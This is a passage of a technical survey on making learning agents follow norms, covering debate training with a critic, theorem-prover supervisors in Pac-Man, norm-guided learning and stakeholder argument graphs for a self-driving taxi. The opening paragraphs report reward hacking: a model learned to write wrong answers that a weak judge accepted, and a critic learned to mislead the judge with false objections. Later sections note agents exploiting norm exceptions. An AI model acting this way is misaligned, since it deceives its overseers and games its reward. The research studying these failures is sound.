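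The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model that learned directly from the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

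In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also prevent the critic from explaining complicated errors. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, though letting the writer reply to the criticism compensated for that.

Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. One difference is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent,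 2026) cites a result that, for models not trained to debate, exchanging arguments does not by itself raise the expected share of correct answers.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that if debaters become more capable than their judge, training may reinforce sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible. The prover-estimator theorem doesn't settle whether training would reinforce such errors in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because their critic writes objections instead of estimating probabilities and the debate never splits the problem into subclaims.

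### Lower error without a proof

A developer can reply that better-informed training still reduces error, and that a proof can't help when nobody can write the model it requires. The mathematics experiment supports this. At peak accuracy, debate produced about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems than the baseline, without a formal model of what makes a solution correct.

The reply also applies to agents with a shield. The shield's guarantee holds even if the advice is bad, and good advice may reduce how often the shield intervenes, as the penalty for unsafe proposals did in Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiment.

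Without a shield or some other proof, the developer has to measure the reduction in failures, which takes more runs as failures become rarer. If advice is supposed to halve a robot's accident rate of one in 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 60,000 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 20,000.

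## Supervising an agent with a theorem prover for norms

An agent that learns from expert arguments can still act against them. A normative supervisor removes actions that break a norm before the agent chooses, much as a shield removes unsafe ones. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version built around a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. In each state, the prover determines which actions the norms forbid.

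The supervisor needs only the labels of the current state, the available actions, and norms that include any relevant immediate effects of those actions. Unlike a shield, it does not need a list of possible next states. Engineers can also change the norms without retraining the agent. However, the prover's conclusions cover only one action in one state, not a whole run. The system combines reinforcement learning with a logic closely related to argumentation, but it lacks the model of the environment it would need to prove anything about the long term.

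### A logic for rules with exceptions

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has four main ingredients:

- A *strict rule* holds without exception.
- A *defeasible rule* holds unless something overrides it.
- A *defeater* can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion itself. It usually expresses a permission.
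- A *superiority relation* states which of two conflicting rules wins.

The car from the first section must not stop on the road unless a police officer signals. An engineer can write the prohibition as a defeasible rule and the signal as a defeater. When an officer signals, the prohibition no longer follows, so the car may stop but doesn't have to. If the engineer writes "if an officer signals, stop" as a defeasible rule and ranks it above the prohibition, the car must stop when an officer signals. If the prohibition is a strict rule, the car must not stop even then.

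To prove an obligation, the prover looks for a supporting rule whose conditions hold. It then checks whether each applicable rule against the obligation is defeated by a stronger rule. The running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

These steps resemble an exchange of arguments, and researchers have made the link to Dung's frameworks precise. *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic* (Governatori, Maher and colleagues, 2004) defines two defeasible logics in terms of arguments and attacks. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) adds obligations and permissions. In this framework, a defeater becomes an argument that can attack others but never supports a further conclusion.

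However, the results do not always match the grounded extension. *On ASPIC+ and Defeasible Logic* (Lam, Governatori and Riveret, 2016) describes a trial with two equally strong pieces of evidence, one for and one against the defendant's responsibility. Responsibility would imply guilt, and by default a defendant is not guilty. Standard defeasible logic cannot establish responsibility, so it drops the argument for guilt and concludes "not guilty". The grounded extension contains neither verdict, because the argument for guilt still attacks the default.

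In the standard logic, several rules can also jointly defeat the rules against them, even if no single rule defeats them all. Suppose a general and a bishop order a crusader to kill, while a captain and a priest order him not to. The general outranks only the captain, and the bishop outranks only the priest. In this logic, the crusader should kill, because a stronger order to kill defeats each order not to. Under Dung's most cautious method, the grounded extension contains no argument for killing. The supervisor's proof rules follow the standard logic on both points, so the supervisor can reach a conclusion where the grounded extension supports none.

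### One decision in Pac-Man

In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, the player moves Pac-Man through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts, which end the game if they catch him. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) imposed a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts.

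Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3), with no walls around it, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at (2, 5). The decision then takes five steps:

1. The supervisor translates the state into facts: the two positions, and that the ghost is scared.
2. A strict rule states that a ghost at (2, 5) is in range to the north of (2, 3), because the ghost and Pac-Man could both move to (2, 4).
3. The vegan norm, a defeasible rule without conditions, states that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.
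4. Another rule states that if a scared ghost is in range to the north and Pac-Man must not eat it, Pac-Man must not go north. The prover finds no rule against this conclusion, so the prohibition holds.
5. The supervisor removes "north" from the list. The agent takes whichever of the remaining actions (south, east, west or stop) has the highest Q-value.

The rules are cautious, since they forbid going north even though the ghost may well move elsewhere. The software generates only the position rules that apply in the current state, so the prover rarely has to handle more than 50 rules. On a laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

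Each agent trained on 250 games and was tested on 1,000, in a maze where a blue ghost and an orange ghost moved at random. The "hungry" agent had learned to eat scared ghosts for points, and the "safe" agent to avoid all ghosts. The "vegetarian" norm forbids eating the blue ghost but not the orange one.

| Norm | Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
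|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| none | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| vegan | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| vegan | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| vegetarian | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Under the vegan norm, the hungry agent ate about 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game instead of 0.87, and won about as often as before. Its average score fell by 398 points, and about 340 of those were points for eating ghosts, which the norm was meant to prevent.

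### When every action breaks a norm

The vegan agents still ate a few ghosts because Pac-Man sometimes has no allowed action. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens only when Pac-Man is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit, or in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost may move into Pac-Man's cell. The proof is by counting exits. A dead end has one exit and a corridor or corner has two, so two ghosts are enough to block them, but they can't block all three or four exits of a junction.

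This count assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit. Under the paper's range rules, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man blocks two exits if the cells around that corner are all open. A second ghost can then block the third exit and rule out stopping. The proof therefore needs a maze of narrow corridors, with no open two-by-two square of cells.

The supervisor records every position in which no action is allowed. In nearly all such positions in the vegan tests, Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts, and this dead end occurred once in 2,000 games. The records also helped the researchers find a different problem in an early vegetarian test, where Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The move broke no norm because the ghost was not yet labelled "scared" when the prover checked it, but the ghost became scared just before the game determined which of them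 was eaten.

When no action is allowed, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each action in turn, it assumes that the agent is obliged to take that action, runs the prover, and computes

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

The agent then chooses among the actions with the highest score. This took 45.6 milliseconds on average, because the prover has to run once for each action.

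The score can also cover contrary-to-duty norms, which apply once another norm has been broken. The standard example is a duty not to kill, and a duty to kill gently if one kills at all. The researchers added a norm requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. In one recorded position, with a ghost to the east and another around a corner to the northwest, stopping became the only recommended action because moving would break both norms. The score gives every rule equal weight, so it can favour breaking one serious norm over breaking two trivial ones.

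### Looking only one step ahead

The supervisor doesn't keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where ghosts are about to trap it. A classical shield with a model of the ghosts' movements works backwards from the bad states, so it could block the entrance. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a one-way street that leads to a private road. By the time the supervisor forbids the private road, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. If the car had taken the norms into account when planning, it would have taken another route.

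Engineers can add norms that forbid an agent to approach a trap, but the agent's policy doesn't account for them. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, although it doesn't need power pellets to win. The policy still ranked moving into a forbidden cell first and sometimes ranked stopping second, so Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught it. The forbidden cells also created four more places where ghosts could trap it. When the researchers forbade whole regions around the power pellets, Pac-Man could no longer reach all the food and lost every game.

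### Learning to avoid violations

The obvious remedy is to use the prover during training as well. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) introduced norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns two separate sets of Q-values. One estimates future reward as usual, and the other estimates future violations, with a penalty of −1 for each action the prover finds forbidden and 0 for any other action.

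The agent chooses between actions by *lexicographic selection*. It keeps the actions with the best violation value, and among these it takes the one with the highest reward value. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes:

| Route | Violation value | Reward value |
|---|---|---|
| main aisle | −0.1 | 6 |
| side aisle | −0.1 | 8 |
| forklift lane | −0.5 | 12 |

The robot takes the side aisle. The method's full name is *thresholded* lexicographic selection, because it treats all violation values above a chosen threshold as equally good. With a threshold of −0.5, the three routes would tie on violations and the robot would take the forklift lane. Neufeld sets the threshold at 0, which no violation value can exceed, so the agent always minimizes expected violations first.

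The size of the penalty then makes no difference, because a penalty of −100 would multiply every violation value by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged. If the agent instead adds the two values, the weight on violations matters. With a weight of 1, the forklift lane scores higher than the side aisle, 11.5 to 7.9. With a weight of 20, it scores lower, 2 to 6.

The reward for the robot in the first section favours a fast policy that occasionally hits people. If hitting someone counts as a violation, lexicographic selection ranks that policy below a slower one that never hits anyone, whatever the reward for speed. To rank them correctly, the agent has to learn accurate violation values, which is difficult when violations are rare.

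The table shows results over 1,000 test games in a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, after 9,000 training games. An agent using a weighted sum learned the same policy as the one using lexicographic selection.

| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary learning | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| ordinary learning with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| norm-guided learning | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
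| norm-guided learning with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped Pac-Man from eating the ghost but made it play much worse. With norm-guided learning alone, Pac-Man played well but still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. With both, Pac-Man won most often and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, in another power-pellet accident. In a dissertation on both methods, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) also concludes that they are effective but flawed and work best together.

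The full maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimated them from a few features, such as the number of nearby ghosts. With lexicographic selection, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the norm, because no amount of reward can outweigh even a small difference in violation value. An agent that used a weighted sum did play, and ate 0.034 ghosts per game without a supervisor and 0.021 with one. An ordinary agent with a supervisor ate 0.043.

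The choice of features also limits which norms an agent can learn. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts, the norm-guided agent kept avoiding both blue and orange ghosts because its features did not distinguish them. With separate features for each colour, it ate an average of 0.81 blue ghosts per game, but also ate 20 orange ones over 1,000 games.

### Counting violations

Norm-guided learning gives every forbidden action the same penalty, so it can't handle contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld shows this with the Travelling Merchant, a game in which the agent crosses a map to a market and earns reward for the wood and ore it collects and delivers. Bandits attack in some areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by unloading its goods. The merchant must stay out of these dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must negotiate. On the test map,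 it can avoid the second dangerous area but not the first.

The norm-guided merchant took the right route but fought the bandits. Being in the dangerous area already broke a norm, so fighting and unloading both scored −1, and fighting let the merchant keep its goods.

The remedy is to count the norms that each action breaks. Fighting in the dangerous area breaks two, and unloading breaks one. The agent now chooses in three stages:

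1. Keep the actions with the best violation value.
2. Among these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest reward value.

With this method, the merchant unloaded its goods.

Counting violations also required a better definition of them. The earlier versions checked whether the prover could derive a prohibition on an action, which fails if there are several ways to meet an obligation. Suppose unloading and singing both count as negotiating. If the duty to negotiate implied both a duty to unload and a duty to sing, each duty would forbid the other action, because the agent can do only one thing at a time. Neufeld instead adds the chosen action to the facts and counts each obligation that the prover cannot then show to be met. The prover can derive that the merchant has negotiated if it sings or unloads, but not if it fights,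 so fighting counts as a violation.

On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant chose to enter the second one because avoiding it would have forced the merchant through two more. Designers may well want this trade-off, but the violation value measures it crudely. The penalty is −1 for any step with a violation, however many norms that step breaks, so the agent prefers one step that breaks three norms to two steps that break one norm each. Later violations also count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, violations ten and eleven steps ahead carry a combined penalty of 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, so the agent would accept both to avoid a single violation now.

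### Computing the answers in advance

Running the prover at every step slows training and repeats much of the work, because many states have the same labels. Neufeld therefore proposes a *normative filter*, a table that gives the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and every action. For the merchant, the prover filled this table in 484 milliseconds. After that, 3,000 training episodes took 21 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds.

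The number of combinations doubles with each label. Ten labels give about a thousand and thirty give about a billion, although engineers can leave out combinations that never occur. The table also doesn't record which norm an action breaks, so Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever the agent violates a norm, to produce a report for the engineers.

Some limits remain even with counting and the filter. Norms always take priority over the task, even an urgent one, and all norms have the same weight. The agent can also learn to exploit exceptions, since an action that an exception permits carries no penalty. The logic cannot express obligations that involve time, such as deadlines. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) cites a follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan that uses restraining bolts, which are extra rewards tied to temporal-logic formulas.

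## Judging an agent by the arguments of several stakeholders

Neufeld's supervisor applies a single set of rules, but the people affected by an agent may disagree about what the rules should be. Police want no cars standing in the traffic lane, while a taxi company wants to pick up customers where they are waiting. Both may accept the norm against stopping on the road and still disagree about its exceptions. Alcaraz built π-NoCCHIO for such cases. A model of each stakeholder supplies arguments about whether a norm applies, and a reinforcement learning agent trains on the outcome. The system combines argumentation with reinforcement learning but does not use formal verification.

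### Two forerunners

Alcaraz had already used arguments to produce rewards in *AJAR* (2023), written with three co-authors. In that paper, judging agents train other agents to distribute energy responsibly in a smart grid. Each judging agent is a program responsible for one moral value, such as environmental sustainability. Some arguments in its graph support the learner's last action ("low gas emissions"), some count against it ("high gas emissions"), and others only attack other arguments. For example, "not often activated" can defeat the "high gas emissions" argument.

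After each action, the judge selects the arguments that hold in the current state and computes the grounded extension. One possible score is the number of accepted arguments in favour divided by the number accepted on either side. If neither side has an accepted argument, the score is 0.5.

AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the reward for the task. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* (Chaput, 2022) describes a related system that uses logic rules instead of arguments and averages the judges' scores. If one judge gives 1 and another gives 1/3, the agent receives 2/3.

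Averaging lets a high score offset a judge's objection. Suppose an action earns 1 for the task, 1 from the first judge and 0 from the second, an average of 0.67. An action that earns 0.5 for the task and 0.7 from each judge averages only 0.63, so the agent learns to prefer the action that one judge completely rejects. Alcaraz considers such trade-offs acceptable in ethics but not for norms, which are obligations. The choice of merging function is also largely arbitrary. Since each judge works alone, an argument in one graph cannot answer an argument in another.

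Jiminy, named after the cricket that acts as Pinocchio's conscience, puts all stakeholders' arguments into one graph. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, give the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The graph has five arguments:

- A (parents): The house should alert the parents and therefore not the police.
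- B (law): The behaviour is illegal, so the house should alert the police.
- C (manufacturer): The house should respect its customers' privacy and not alert the police.
- D (child): Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
- E (observation): The smoking is recreational.

D attacks B, but E defeats D. B and A attack each other, as do B and C. The grounded extension therefore contains only E and does not settle whether to alert the police. Of the two preferred extensions, which are less cautious, {B, E} supports alerting the police and {A, C, E} opposes it.

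To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments, with legality first and health last. If the system compares the highest-ranked value on each side, the side supported by legality wins and the house alerts the police. If it compares the lowest-ranked values, the result is a tie, because that value is health on both sides. Whether the house reports the teenager therefore depends on a ranking and a comparison rule that somebody chose in advance.

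A later version of Jiminy first checks whether the arguments alone settle the conflict, then combines the stakeholders' norms, and only as a last resort uses rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

Jiminy has no learning component and selects permitted actions before the agent acts, so it cannot learn from their consequences and may lead the agent into a situation where every option breaks a norm. It also has to reason in real time on the device. Alcaraz also raises a privacy concern, because the system stores the stakeholders' models. A manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with business partners, and may therefore supply as few arguments as possible.

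### From a state to a violation signal

π-NoCCHIO moves the debate to the training phase and holds it after each action. The stakeholders' models no longer argue about what the agent should do. They argue about whether a norm applies in the state the agent has reached. For each norm, the procedure has five steps:

1. Extract facts from the state, such as "on the road" from the vehicle's position.
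2. Let each stakeholder's model, called an avatar, turn these facts into arguments. Its rules state what counts as what, for example that a highway counts as a high-speed road.
3. Merge the avatars' arguments and attacks into one graph, in which the norm is itself an argument.
4. Compute the grounded extension. If it contains the norm, no exception holds.
5. Return −1 if the extension contains the norm and the agent has not complied with it. Otherwise, return 0.

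If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can remove one of the attacks. If the norm's status is still undecided, the procedure treats the norm as rejected and returns 0, so an unresolved dispute never counts against the agent. Designers who would prefer the agent to comply when a norm's status is undecided would have to reverse this default.

The signals for all norms are summed, so breaking two norms at once gives −2. Designers can also weight the norms differently, or keep the signals separate and rank the norms.

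Like Neufeld's norm-guided agent, this agent learns separate Q-values for reward and violations and selects actions lexicographically, prioritizing avoiding violations over gaining reward. For tasks that end after a limited time, Alcaraz recommends not discounting future violations, so a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one, unlike in Neufeld's method.

### A taxi near a car park

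Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city road close to an almost empty car park. The norm is "do not stop, if on the road". The taxi company and law enforcement each have an avatar, and together they can produce four arguments about exceptions:

| Argument | Avatar | Attacks | Holds in this state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vehicle is a taxi | taxi company | the norm | yes |
| the taxi is not in service | taxi company | "the vehicle is a taxi" | no |
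| a parking spot is near | law enforcement | "the vehicle is a taxi" | yes |
| this is a high-speed road | law enforcement | "the vehicle is a taxi" | no |

The parking argument holds if a car park within 40 metres has at least 10 free spaces. Nothing attacks this argument, so the grounded extension contains it. It defeats the exception for taxis, which was the only attack on the norm, so the norm applies. The taxi has stopped on the road, so the signal is −1.

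The company's avatar argues for an exception to the speed limit because traffic is light, and the law's avatar replies that no exceptions apply in cities. The speed limit therefore also applies, but a stationary taxi complies with it, so the signal for this norm is 0.

After many such judgements, the taxi has learned what to expect from each action. In Alcaraz's example, it is approaching a customer, again with a car park nearby and a speed limit of 50 km/h:

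| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 100 | −1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi rules out both stopping and driving at 70 km/h, because each would break a norm. Of the other two actions, driving at 50 km/h has the higher reward, so the taxi continues to the car park at that speed. If the car park were full, the exception for taxis would apply, and stopping would be permitted and would have the highest reward.

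The agent receives only the signals, not the arguments. It can learn an exception only if its observations include the facts the exception depends on. If the taxi could not detect free parking spaces, and half the car parks it passed were full, its violation value for stopping would settle near −0.5. It would then avoid stopping even where the exception permitted it.

### Allowing some violations

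Strict lexicographic selection can reject a much more rewarding action because of a tiny difference in expected violations, even if the difference is only an error in learning. Alcaraz therefore proposes a variant with a tolerance δ, which keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best one. Take three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
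| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

The strict rule chooses a. With δ = 0.3, a and c both remain, and the agent takes c because its reward is higher. With δ = 1, it takes b. Neufeld's threshold is a fixed violation value, but this tolerance is relative to the best action available in the current state.

The tolerance applies again at every step. Standard Q-learning calculates an action's violation value as if the agent will minimize violations from the next step on. An agent with δ = 0.3 could make ten choices in a row that are each 0.3 worse than the best, adding three expected violations in total. The δ-shield has a similar weakness because it also does not track the risks already taken.

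### Tests on a small grid

Alcaraz tested the system on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and wall. The taxi has to collect a passenger and reach a building within 60 steps. Three norms prohibit driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the two stakeholders are again the taxi company and law enforcement. One passenger waits on the road and the other at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for the extra time needed to collect them. The taxi gains 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses 1 point per step, or 0.5 at high speed.

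In the basic version and the first variation, the taxi trained for 2 million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop.

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| B | 50 points for a pickup, no time cost before it | the maximum reward of 140.5, without violations |
| C | a simulated operator sometimes cancels exceptions to the speed limit | the taxi complied when the operator intervened |
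| D | a pavement tile offers a shortcut | only the agent with δ = 1 took it, for more reward and one violation |

In version A, the taxi lost two points because it observed the time only in blocks of five steps. It could not tell exactly when morning would end and the exception for taxis would begin, so it took a step back instead of collecting its passenger. In version B, it waited until evening, when an exception for late taxis would let it drive faster. Waiting for the exception is an example of norm avoidance, which a later section discusses.

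Both agents in these tests used π-NoCCHIO, one with the strict rule and one with the tolerance. Neither was compared with Neufeld's agent, so the results do not show whether training with arguments from several stakeholders produces a better agent than training with a single set of rules. The largest graph had only four arguments, including the norm, and an engineer could easily have written it as a few defeasible rules. The main reason for separate avatars is that different parties can write and contest them, but no real stakeholders took part.

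Larger graphs should not be an obstacle. Computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average. At that speed, 2 million evaluations would take about 3.3 hours for each norm. Training would need fewer evaluations, because the graph matters only when the agent has not complied with the norm.

### Learning the arguments from data

Someone also has to write the avatars. A manufacturer can pay an engineer to do this, but the owner of a household robot probably has neither the time nor the expertise. Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) learns an argument graph from records of behaviour. It finds exceptions to a known norm, and Alcaraz refers designers to existing methods for finding the norms themselves.

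Each value of each attribute in the data, such as "parking nearby: yes", can become an argument. The graph also has two special arguments: the target, which represents the decision to predict, and λ, which can attack only the target. Any argument that attacks λ therefore supports the decision.

Suppose the data record when drivers stop on the road, and ARIA finds three attacks: λ attacks "stop", "taxi" attacks λ, and "parking nearby" attacks "taxi". For a taxi with no parking nearby, "taxi" defeats λ, so the grounded extension contains "stop" and the graph predicts that the driver stops. If there is parking nearby, "parking nearby" defeats "taxi", so λ defeats "stop" and the graph predicts that the driver continues.

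ARIA starts with only the target and searches for better graphs by adding one attack at a time. It looks for the lowest value of

wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)².

The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors always wins, and the number of attacks only breaks ties.

Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. One variant, n-ARIA, adds arguments that hold when a fact is absent. The bipolar variant lets arguments support as well as attack each other. The table shows percentage accuracy on data not used for training, averaged over ten runs.

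| Dataset | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

ARIA averages 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for the SVM, but only because the SVM did badly on the heart disease dataset. Without that dataset, the SVM leads by 95.9% to 93.9%. ARIA's advantage is that people can inspect the graph behind a prediction.

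The test most closely related to norms used 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA reached 98.4% accuracy. In one case, its graph justified saving two people over five who were crossing illegally, on the grounds that the two were crossing legally and both groups included the same number of children. It is not yet known whether such explanations help the people affected. Rago and colleagues call the lack of user studies a crucial gap in research that combines argumentation with machine learning.

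Alcaraz tested ARIA separately and did not train the taxi on graphs learned from data. A graph with 94% accuracy would misjudge about one case in 17, and an agent trained on it could learn those mistakes. The records also show what people do, which may differ from what they think is right. If most drivers stop illegally outside an airport, ARIA may learn an exception for airports. Alcaraz also notes that real data are noisy and may mix groups with different views of the same norm.

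### Removing the judges after training

After training, the agent needs only its Q-values, so the avatars can be removed before the taxi goes into service. Alcaraz recommends this for privacy, because anyone who inspects the taxi's software won't find the company's arguments. The taxi also no longer has to evaluate any graphs. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars and compute which norms applied at the time. Alcaraz suggests that investigators should need legal authorization to do this, as police do to search a home.

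Nothing checks the actions of an agent deployed without its judges. In Neufeld's experiments, the norm-guided Pac-Man ate ghosts far more often without a supervisor checking its actions than with one. Such an agent also cannot take account of a new norm until someone retrains it, whereas engineers can update Neufeld's supervisor at any time.

Leaving π-NoCCHIO's judges connected would not fully solve this. They evaluate a state only after the agent has reached it, so they could report a violation but not prevent it. Keeping only the law's avatar, which contains less confidential information, would distort the judgements, because the exception for taxis comes from the company's avatar. Without that exception, every stop on the road would count as a violation.

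The operator still has a manual override after the judges are gone. The agent's observations can include a switch for each norm, which an operator sets to "on", "off" or "let the judges decide". During training, the switches change at random so that the agent learns to respond to them. In service, the operator can force a norm to apply or suspend it, but cannot add one that was not in the training. The operator also has to notice the problem in time, and an attacker who gained access to the switches could turn norms off. Alcaraz's remedy is to provide no switch for the most sensitive norms.

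Removing the judges is easier to justify if there is other evidence that the trained agent complies. Alcaraz states that the system gives no formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour and that the evidence for each component is empirical. The grounded extension follows exactly from the facts and the avatars, but the agent may still learn the wrong behaviour from correct signals.

It is also unclear whether the method works beyond small problems. Alcaraz has not tested it with deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and warns that the agent may not learn well enough with it. A real taxi would probably need such a network and a reliable way to extract facts from camera images.

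A proof should be feasible for the taxi on the grid. The 100 cells, 60 time steps and four combinations of waiting passengers give at most 24,000 states, fewer than the model checker analysed for the bridge-repair policy. But someone would first have to express the norms and their exceptions in a form that a model checker can use.

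## Translating norms with exceptions into constraints that can be verified

A shield or a model checker needs one fixed formula, whereas an argumentation graph gives a fresh verdict on each norm in every state. For a single norm, an engineer can write the formula by hand. The car in the first section must not stop on the road unless a police officer signals, and the exception fails if the signal is for the opposite lane:

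| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| do not stop on the road | □¬(road ∧ stop) |
| with the exception for a signal | □¬(road ∧ stop ∧ ¬signal) |
| with the exception to that exception | □¬(road ∧ stop ∧ ¬(signal ∧ ¬opposite)) |

The last formula forbids stopping on the road in exactly the states where the grounded extension contains the prohibition. But the engineer had to rewrite the condition for each change, which becomes hard when many norms interact, whereas in the graph each change only added an argument and an attack.

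### Letting a theorem prover write the formula

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) uses the theorem prover behind the normative supervisor to translate norms into constraints. For every combination of labels, the algorithm uses the prover to determine which obligations hold and whether the facts meet them. A combination with an unmet obligation is bad, and the resulting formula states that the agent never enters a state with a bad combination. The car's four labels have 16 combinations, three of which are bad.

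A run provably satisfies the formula exactly when it breaks no norm, as long as the norms refer only to labels or to terms defined from them. As with the normative filter, the number of combinations doubles with each additional label, but the algorithm runs only once, before training. It works with any defeasible deontic logic that has a prover, and a program that computes grounded extensions could replace the prover.

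Temporal logic cannot express "counts as" rules, but the algorithm can still handle them. In one test with the merchant game, picking up wood counts as deforestation, which counts as harming the environment, which the norms forbid. An exception lets the merchant pick up wood if it carries none. The prover applies these rules before the algorithm writes the formula, so the formula mentions only the merchant's surroundings and its load. The formula therefore doesn't show why the action is banned, and engineers who change the definition of deforestation must rerun the algorithm.

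### What the formula leaves out

Permissions are harder to translate. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no temporal-logic formula can express an obligation itself. Suppose a formula meant "it is obligatory to stop at red lights" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would mean "it is not obligatory to stop at red lights", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy the negation. A run that stops at every red light would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

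A formula can therefore describe compliant runs, but not the norms behind them. This matters when the rules change. Suppose the city also bans stopping outside hospitals. In defeasible deontic logic, the existing permission to stop at an officer's signal can block the new ban as well. The old formula contains that permission only as a condition on one ban, so an engineer has to add it to the formula for the new ban.

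Contrary-to-duty norms cause the most trouble. One example is the merchant's fallback duty to hand over its goods if bandits attack it in a dangerous area, which it is forbidden to enter. If the formula forbids the merchant from ever breaking a norm, the fallback duty never applies, and the merchant can't leave its home area because it would have to cross a dangerous one. If the formula instead accepts a broken norm whenever the merchant meets the fallback duty, the ban on dangerous areas has no effect. The merchant's best route then crosses both dangerous areas, although it could avoid the second. The normative supervisor produced the intended behaviour.

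Treating the fallback duty as an exception does not help. In an example from Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter's *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one anyway, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception, so they may have a fence of any colour without breaking a rule. A white fence elsewhere is still a violation, though a lesser one. The paper encodes norms in answer set programming, where a solver looks for the conclusions that break the fewest and least important constraints. When this encoding filtered Pac-Man's actions, he ate 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 0.04 with the theorem prover. The encoding took about a third less time, but it also looks only one step ahead.

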